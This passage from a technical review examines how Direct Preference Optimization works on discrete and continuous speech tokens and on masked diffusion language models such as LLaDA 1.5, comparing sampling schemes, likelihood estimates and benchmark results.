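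Tian and colleagues also tried pairs like those in *SpeechAlign*, with a real recording preferred over a generated one. After only 20 updates, the implicit reward ranked 99.9 percent of these pairs correctly, but the resulting speech was worse than when both versions in each pair were generated. The model had apparently learned an easy way to tell encoded recordings from its own output without learning much about producing good speech. An image model may learn a similar shortcut from encoded photographs.

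The first round of *SpeechAlign* improved the speech less than the second did, which fits this account. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the early rejected outputs were too different from the real ones to teach the model much. Their method may have suffered less from the shortcut because it trained only the first codebook, which leaves out the finer acoustic detail where encoded and generated speech may differ most.

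In *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) compared two outside sources of preferred speech. They trained CosyVoice, a 300-million-parameter model, to prefer either real recordings or the output of a stronger system, Qwen3-TTS, over its own speech. The last two columns show the average change in log-probability per token on a fixed set of utterances.

| Preferred speech (β = 0.1) | WER, LibriTTS | WER, Seed-TTS | Preferred speech, nats per token | Model's original speech, nats per token |
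|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.87% | 4.27% | – | – |
| Real recordings | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.348 | −1.448 |
| Qwen3-TTS | 3.27% | 2.60% | −0.318 | −1.400 |

Although the probabilities changed by nearly the same amount in both cases, the model's speech became less intelligible when the preferred examples were real recordings and more intelligible when they were synthetic. Likelihood displacement therefore did not determine the outcome, but the quality of the preferred speech after tokenization may have. Vu and colleagues found that the real recordings lost most of their advantage in word error rate over CosyVoice after being encoded and decoded, while Qwen3-TTS kept its advantage.

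In both runs the margin grew by about 1.1 nats per token. Even for a clip of 100 tokens, that is 110 nats, five times the margin needed to reduce the loss to 0.1. Preference training can evidently change a model's probabilities for discrete speech tokens a great deal. In the Qwen3-TTS run, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.64 nats per token, measured on the original model's outputs. In the Janus-Pro image run, it was 0.041 nats for a whole picture, or about 0.00007 per token. The two studies measured it on different kinds of context, but that difference cannot plausibly explain a factor of thousands.

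CosyVoice's word error rate rose to 29.78 percent on LibriTTS and 63.02 percent on Seed-TTS when preference training used real recordings and β = 0.01. Tian and colleagues had found 0.01 to be the best of three values when both outputs in each pair came from their model. A penalty this weak seems safer with such pairs, although the studies also used different models and amounts of training.

### The same sound with different tokens

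A codec can encode the same sound as different token sequences, just as an image tokenizer can with a picture. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Inconsistency in Discrete Audio Tokens*, encoded short slices of speech twice, once alone and once as part of the full recording, and counted how many tokens matched.

| Codec | First codebook | Eighth codebook | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|
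| EnCodec | 74.7% | 17.9% | 40.5% |
| SpeechTokenizer | 41.5% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| FunCodec | 29.3% | 0.6% | 6.9% |

The mismatch arises because the encoder uses the surrounding sound to compute each vector. In one encoder, a vector depends on 2,718 audio samples, or 0.17 seconds at 16,000 samples per second. The slices lasted 0.2 seconds, so nearly every vector lost part of its context. Longer slices should match better. Later codebooks do worse partly because choosing a different entry from the first codebook changes the remainder that the others encode. People can hardly hear the difference between the two versions.

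The inconsistency makes speech harder to learn. Liu, Guo and colleagues trained a codec to give similar vectors to a slice of audio with and without its context, and to a recording before and after an inaudible change of phase. In their experiment, which did not involve DPO, a speech model trained on this codec's tokens had a word error rate of 1.84 percent, compared with 4.73 percent for the same design without these constraints.

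*SpeechAlign* used SpeechTokenizer, in which fewer than half of the first-codebook tokens matched, and DPO still improved its speech. Inconsistent tokens therefore do not always prevent preference training from working, but they may weaken it. Nobody has run the same DPO experiment with both a consistent and an inconsistent codec. *SpeechAlign* also kept the generated tokens as they were, so re-encoding never altered its rejected outputs.

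### DPO when each token is a vector

DiTAR, a speech model with 400 million parameters, generates continuous tokens, each a vector of 256 numbers, without a codebook. A language model reads the text and the speech so far, and a small diffusion model then turns random noise into the next token. *Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) adapted DPO to this design and called the result ARDM-DPO.

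The exact probability of a clip is again out of reach, so the derivation follows Diffusion-DPO, except that a path now runs through all the denoising steps of the first token, then those of the second, and so on. Let y_n^t be the nth token with noise added at level t, and u_n^t the direction in which the noisy token should move, which the network v has to predict. For each token, the error change is

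$$D_n(y)=\lVert v_\theta(y_n^t,y_{<n})-u_n^t\rVert^2-\lVert v_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_n^t,y_{<n})-u_n^t\rVert^2$$

The network sees the earlier tokens y_{<n} of the same clip without noise. With N_w and N_l for the numbers of tokens in the two clips and d = 256, the loss is

$$L=-\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{d}\left[\frac{1}{N_w}\sum_{n}D_n(y^w)-\frac{1}{N_l}\sum_{n}D_n(y^l)\right]\right)$$

averaged over pairs, noise and noise levels. Unlike ordinary DPO for text, it averages over tokens instead of summing, so a clip does not count for more because it is longer. At β = 200, a loss of 0.1 requires the two clips' average squared errors per number to move about 0.011 apart. At β = 1,600, 0.0014 is enough.

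The first task was to make speech less monotonous. For each text and voice sample, DiTAR generated 32 versions. The versions with the most and least pitch variation formed a pair, which gave 256,000 pairs in total. The table compares DPO with two alternatives: choosing the most varied of 64 samples without training, and repeated supervised training on the most varied samples.

| Method | Pitch variation | Speaker similarity | WER |
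|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 14.2 | 0.770 | 5.17% |
| Most varied of 64 samples | 26.6 | 0.770 | 4.93% |
| Supervised, last round | 20.1 | 0.756 | 5.99% |
| DPO, β = 200, 200 updates | 29.2 | 0.765 | 3.73% |

A single sample from the DPO model varied more in pitch than the best of 64 samples from the original model. Listeners found the DPO model more expressive in 84.7 percent of comparisons. They mostly judged naturalness a tie, but when they had a preference, they chose the original more often (13.5 percent of comparisons, against 5 percent for the DPO model). The test had only 38 prompts.

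The second task was accuracy on long Chinese sentences with repeated phrases, where such models tend to skip or insert words. The researchers used a small speech recognition model to score 16 versions and paired the best with the worst, which produced 430,000 pairs. After 9,000 updates at β = 1,600, the character error rate on 400 difficult sentences fell from 8.37 to 6.32 percent. Speaker similarity stayed the same, and listeners mostly heard no difference in naturalness.

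Training was still unstable even without a codebook, in ways familiar from text and diffusion images. On the pitch task, speaker similarity kept falling at every β tested, so the researchers had to stop early. The prediction error tended to rise on the preferred clips as well as the rejected ones. On the second task, a β of 400 or less made recognition worse within 300 updates, and a β of 6,400 or more made learning very slow.

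### Models that combine the two

Mistral AI's *Voxtral TTS* (Liu, Tacnet and colleagues, 2026) predicts both discrete tokens and continuous values. For every 80 milliseconds of speech, a language model predicts one token from an 8,192-entry codebook trained to reflect the words. A small flow-matching model, a relative of diffusion models, then generates 36 continuous values for the acoustic detail, and the system rounds each one to one of 21 levels. Training summed an ordinary DPO loss for the codebook tokens and a loss like DiTAR's for the acoustic values.

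WER fell on nine of ten test sets, most of all in German (from 4.08 to 0.83 percent), but rose in Hindi from 3.39 to 4.99 percent. Speaker similarity hardly changed. The developers needed a very low learning rate of 0.00000008 and found training sensitive to the continuous loss. They stopped after one pass because longer training on synthetic data made the speech more robotic. They did not report results with each loss alone, so we cannot tell how much each kind of token contributed to the gain.

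*NextStep-1* (2025), from the Chinese company StepFun, describes the corresponding design for images. A 14-billion-parameter language model builds an image one token at a time, and a small flow-matching network generates each token as a vector of 64 numbers. For DPO, the developers generated 16 images for each of about 20,000 prompts and scored them with ImageReward. They drew the preferred image from the top four and the rejected one from the other twelve, then trained for 300 steps. The finished model scored 0.63 on GenEval and 85.3 on DPG-Bench. These scores also reflect pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, so they don't show how much DPO changed the images.

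### Discreteness as a barrier

Like the gains on Janus-Pro and Show-o, the speech results show that DPO can work on discrete tokens, but not that discrete tokens respond as well as continuous ones. With discrete tokens, DPO cut recognition errors by a relative 17 percent in *SpeechAlign* and 33 percent in the study by Tian and colleagues. With continuous tokens, it cut them by 24 percent on DiTAR's difficult sentences. These figures are not directly comparable because the three studies used different languages, texts, starting models and numbers of pairs. DiTAR changed most in pitch, but the discrete studies did not train for pitch and have no comparable result.

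Pairs chosen by word error rate (WER) also give speech clearer preference labels than images have, because a recogniser can check nearly every word against the text. An image scorer has no comparable transcript. DPO's success on speech tokens may therefore come as much from the labels as from the tokens, and it does not guarantee similar gains on image tokens.

Automated scores are less reliable for the voice itself. *LatinX* (2025), a study of DPO for multilingual speech, found that listeners strongly preferred its model even where automated similarity scores disagreed. To isolate the effect of the codebook, researchers would have to train two versions of one speech model on the same recordings, one with discrete tokens and one with continuous tokens. They would then use the same scorer to build preference pairs from each version's own samples, tune β and the learning rate separately for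 each, and have listeners judge both.

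## LLaDA 1.5: text from a model whose likelihood must be estimated

Masked diffusion language models generate ordinary text tokens, but they fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. DPO on these models uses text's usual vocabulary and lengths, but lacks the exact log-probability available from an autoregressive model. This helps to separate the effect of estimating the likelihood from the effects of tokenization and length. In *LLaDA 1.5*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained LLaDA, an eight-billion-parameter masked diffusion model, on 350,000 preference pairs. Its scores rose on all nine benchmarks they tested, though some gains were small, and the gains were usually larger when the likelihood estimate was less noisy.

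### Estimating the probability of an answer

LLaDA starts from a reply made entirely of mask tokens, which are placeholders for text it has yet to predict. At each step it predicts every masked token, keeps some of the predictions and masks the rest again. It can fill in the same reply in a huge number of orders, so the reply's exact probability can't be computed in practice, as is also true for diffusion images.

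Training instead uses a lower bound on the log-probability, the evidence lower bound (ELBO). For an answer y with L tokens, hide l of them at random and add up the log-probabilities that the model gives to the hidden ones:

$$B(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{l,\,\text{mask}}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{hidden}}\log p_\theta(y_i\mid \text{visible tokens},x)\right]$$

The number l is drawn uniformly from 1 to L, and the factor L/l scales the sum up to the full length. B is a lower bound because it averages logarithms over the possible orders, while the true value is the logarithm of an average. Suppose the model can generate an answer in two equally likely orders, with a probability of 8 percent in one and 2 percent in the other. Its probability is 5 percent, so its log-probability is −3.00, but the bound is −3.22.

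Computing B exactly would take too many masks, so training estimates it from a few random ones. An estimate from a single mask can be far off. If the mask hides one token of a 200-token answer, the estimate is −2 when the model gives that token a probability of 0.99 and −139 when the probability is 0.5.

Zhu and colleagues put these estimates into the DPO loss in place of the log-probabilities. With a hat for an estimate, the margin becomes

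$$\hat m=\big[\hat B_\theta(y_w)-\hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big]-\big[\hat B_\theta(y_l)-\hat B_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

### Why the noise does not average out

The estimated margin is correct on average, but, as in Diffusion-DPO, the loss computed from it is too high on average because −log σ is convex. For example, with β = 0.1, a pair with a true margin of 22.5 nats might have an estimate that is equally likely to be 0 or 45 nats.

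| Margin | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of 0 nats | 0.693 | 0.50 |
| Estimate of 45 nats | 0.011 | 0.01 |
| Average of the two rows above | 0.352 | 0.26 |
| True margin, 22.5 nats | 0.100 | 0.10 |

The average loss is three and a half times the true one. The average weight is also too high, so training keeps updating the model on a pair it has already separated. For a pair with a true margin of −22.5 nats, the same noise lowers the average weight from 0.90 to 0.74. Noise thus pulls every weight toward one half, which makes the weights a less reliable guide to which pairs need more training.

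Zhu and colleagues show that using larger batches reduces the variance of the loss but not its bias. They also prove that the bias is at most the average standard deviation of the estimated βm, and that the variance the estimate adds for each pair is at most four times the variance of the estimated βm. Reducing the noise in the estimated margin therefore lowers both bounds.

### Getting a less noisy margin

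LLaDA 1.5's method, variance-reduced preference optimization (VRPO), uses the same masks for the trained model and the reference model. Suppose the trained model gives one token a probability of 0.55 and the reference gives it 0.5. If only that token is hidden in a 200-token answer, the two log-likelihood estimates differ by about 19 nats. With independent masks, the reference might be scored on a token that is easier to predict, and the difference could exceed 100 nats even before training, when the two models are identical.

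Zhu and colleagues call this antithetic sampling. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (Jindal, Sang and colleagues, 2025) uses the more usual name, common random numbers. Diffusion-DPO also does this for images when it compares two models on the same noisy latent.

Shared masks also keep the starting loss at ln 2 (about 0.693), because two identical models give identical estimates. With independent masks and four samples, Zhu and colleagues measured a variance of 2,184 in βm, a standard deviation of about 47. If this noise is normally distributed, a run would start with an average loss of about 19, and comparing the loss with 0.693 would not show whether the model had learned.

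VRPO also spreads its samples over different amounts of masking. With n samples divided equally among K masking levels, the variance of an estimate of B is

$$\frac{V_{\text{level}}}{K}+\frac{V_{\text{mask}}}{n}$$

where V_level comes from the choice of how many tokens to hide and V_mask from the choice of which ones. The best division is one mask at each of n levels. This matters because most of the noise comes from the level, according to measurements in *Improving Reasoning for Diffusion Language Models via Group Diffusion Policy Optimization* (2025).

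The remaining remedy is to take more samples. VRPO uses eight per answer, so preference training takes about eight times as much compute, though still less than 0.5 percent of what pretraining takes. Memory can be the tighter limit. *DiRL* (2025) explains that all the samples for a pair enter the loss together, so the processor has to hold every sample's intermediate results until the update.

Some newer models generate text block by block, which adds another source of noise to the likelihood estimate. Existing estimators pick blocks at random, so they may evaluate one block twice and miss another. In *See Every Block Once*, He, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira (2026) evaluate every block exactly once and prove that this lowers the variance for the same number of samples.

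### What changed in LLaDA

The 350,000 pairs covered writing, dialogue, knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Zhu and colleagues ranked answers with a reward model, replaced some with the output of stronger language models, and trained for one pass over the data.

| Benchmark | LLaDA | LLaDA 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 78.6 | 83.3 |
| Math, competition problems | 42.2 | 42.6 |
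| GPQA, science questions | 33.3 | 36.9 |
| HumanEval, coding | 49.4 | 52.4 |
| MBPP, coding | 41.0 | 42.8 |
| IFEval, following instructions | 62.2 | 66.2 |
| Arena-Hard, chat | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| AlignBench, chat in Chinese | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| MT-Bench, chat | 7.2 | 7.3 |

The gain on GSM8K, which has 1,319 test problems, is larger than chance would explain. On HumanEval, the model solved five more of the 164 problems. Stronger models wrote some of the answers, so supervised training on the preferred answers might have produced part of the improvement. The comparison doesn't include a run that tests this.

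Jindal and colleagues at LinkedIn tested the released LLaDA 1.5 on prompts from two other datasets, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. It beat LLaDA in 57.2 percent of comparisons on one and 60.3 percent on the other, which confirms a moderate improvement in chat. Their own method, which learns from single answers labelled good or bad, reached 65.9 and 62.3 percent, but it had the advantage of training on data from the same sources as the test prompts.

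### How much the noise mattered

Zhu and colleagues repeated the training with different sampling schemes. The variances in the table are those of βm and of the gradient.

| Sampling for each answer | Variance of βm | Variance of gradient | GSM8K | IFEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 mask | 44.0 | 13.0 | 80.1 | 63.9 | 13.5 |
| 4 masks at one level | 7.3 | 4.7 | 81.4 | 64.8 | 13.8 |
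| 4 masks at four levels | 2.2 | 2.5 | 82.8 | 66.1 | 13.9 |
| 8 masks at eight levels | 1.0 | 1.6 | 83.3 | 66.2 | 14.3 |
| 4 masks at four levels, not shared | 2,183.7 | 10.6 | 82.0 | 65.8 | 15.6 |

DPO changed the model even with a single mask, which gave 3.5 of the 4.3 points gained on Arena-Hard but only 1.5 of the 4.7 gained on GSM8K. On GSM8K, neighbouring rows differ by less than the roughly three points that chance could produce, so the evidence is the steady rise from one mask to eight.

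The variance of βm fell by a factor of 44 between one mask and eight, while theory predicts a factor of eight. With shared masks, the noise depends on how far the trained model has moved from the reference. If Zhu and colleagues measured each variance on the model trained with that number of masks, part of the difference would come from the models rather than the sampling.

In the last row, where masks are not shared, the variance of βm rose about a thousandfold, yet the scores barely changed and Arena-Hard reached its highest value. Zhu and colleagues suggest that independent masks may expose the model to more varied data. A simpler explanation may be that the reference model contributes no gradient, so noise in its estimate can only change the pairs' weights at random. With a standard deviation of 47, almost every weight is close to 0 or 1, so each update in effect trains at full strength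 on a random half of the pairs. The average update direction is still useful, at least for one pass over the data. The variance of the gradient rose only about fourfold, and it may be a better measure of how much harm the noise does.

Using few samples may be riskier in longer runs. *DARE* (2026) compares online reinforcement learning methods for diffusion language models and finds that those based on the ELBO are more prone to sudden collapse when they use few samples.

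### Other diffusion language models

DPO for discrete diffusion predates LLaDA 1.5. In *Preference-Based Alignment of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Borso, Paglieri and colleagues (2025) derived a loss for models that change tokens in continuous time. Lin, Xiong and colleagues (2026) ran a clearer test on large language models in *AR-MAP*. They trained SDAR-8B with and without VRPO. They also trained Qwen3-8B, the autoregressive model from which SDAR-8B was converted and for which DPO can use exact log-probabilities.

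| Model and training | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard | GSM8K | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDAR-8B, before | 31.3 | 41.1 | 90.3 | 57.1 |
| + DPO with the ELBO | 59.5 | 61.1 | 90.4 | 66.7 |
| + VRPO | 68.3 | 68.1 | 91.6 | 70.3 |
| + weights transferred from Qwen3-8B | 72.8 | 73.6 | 90.8 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 55.5 | 57.4 | 85.8 | 61.6 |
| + DPO with exact log-probabilities | 64.0 | 60.4 | 88.0 | 67.6 |

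VRPO beat plain DPO by 3.6 points on average, which supports reducing noise. But plain DPO with the ELBO had already improved SDAR by 9.6 points, more than exact DPO improved the autoregressive model. SDAR had more room to improve in chat, so the gains are not directly comparable. Dream-7B, a diffusion model converted from Qwen2.5-7B, gained 8.8 points from plain DPO, and its autoregressive relative gained 9.6.

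The transferred weights come from a method that avoids estimating the likelihood. Lin and colleagues trained the autoregressive model with DPO, took the change in its weights, multiplied it by a factor γ and added the result to the diffusion model. With γ = 1, SDAR averaged 63.3, below plain DPO. The best results needed a γ between 2 and 4, chosen separately for each benchmark using training pairs. The method's lead over VRPO may therefore come as much from amplifying the change as from using the exact likelihood. Too much amplification hurt performance, and SDAR's GSM8K score fell to 60.4 at γ = 3.

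### The gap between the bound and the probability

More samples improve the estimate of the bound, but a gap remains between the bound and the log-probability. *d-TreeRPO* (2025) criticises VRPO for ignoring this gap. Zhu and colleagues consider it negligible in a well-trained model, while *GDSD* (2026) calls it non-negligible.

For DPO, the size of the gap matters less than how it changes. Write G for the log-probability minus the bound, which is never negative. The margin computed from the bounds is then

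$$m-\big[G_\theta(y_w)-G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)\big]+\big[G_\theta(y_l)-G_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)\big]$$

where m is the true margin. A gap that stays the same during training drops out. If the gap grows on rejected answers, however, the loss can fall without those answers becoming much less likely.

A two-token example in *SPG* (2025) shows why this could happen. Suppose the model gives a word a probability of 0.9 when its neighbour is visible and 0.1 when the neighbour is hidden, and both cases are equally common. The word's overall probability is 0.5. The bound averages the logarithms of the two probabilities, so it is more sensitive to the smaller one. Lowering 0.1 to 0.0135 reduces the bound by one nat, but the overall probability only falls to 0.457. *SPG* therefore recommends an upper bound for answers that training should make less likely.

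*DiPOD* (2026) tracked the gap in a two-token model small enough for exact calculation. The gap grew substantially under two reinforcement learning methods, though less under the one from *SPG*. Neither method is DPO, and a full answer is much longer than two tokens, so we still don't know how far the gap grows in a model like LLaDA 1.5.

Decoding adds a separate mismatch, because the bound assumes that tokens appear in random order. *GDSD* points out that actual decoders hide tokens again and often work through the text in blocks. Even an exact likelihood under random order would therefore not be the probability that the model produces an answer in use.

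### An inexact likelihood and weak movement

DPO changed LLaDA, SDAR and Dream despite these errors. All three generate text tokens in answers of ordinary length, so comparing sampling schemes shows the effect of the likelihood estimate more directly than comparing text with images could. On LLaDA, a poor estimate reduced the gains, most clearly in mathematics, but did not eliminate them.

Janus-Pro, by contrast, has exact log-probabilities, yet direct preference optimization barely changed the seven-billion-parameter model in Rao and Rachuri's experiment, so estimation noise cannot explain that result. Noise is still a plausible cause of weak or unstable training in models that have to estimate their likelihood, especially with one sample per answer. Training on the same pairs with more samples per answer would test this directly.
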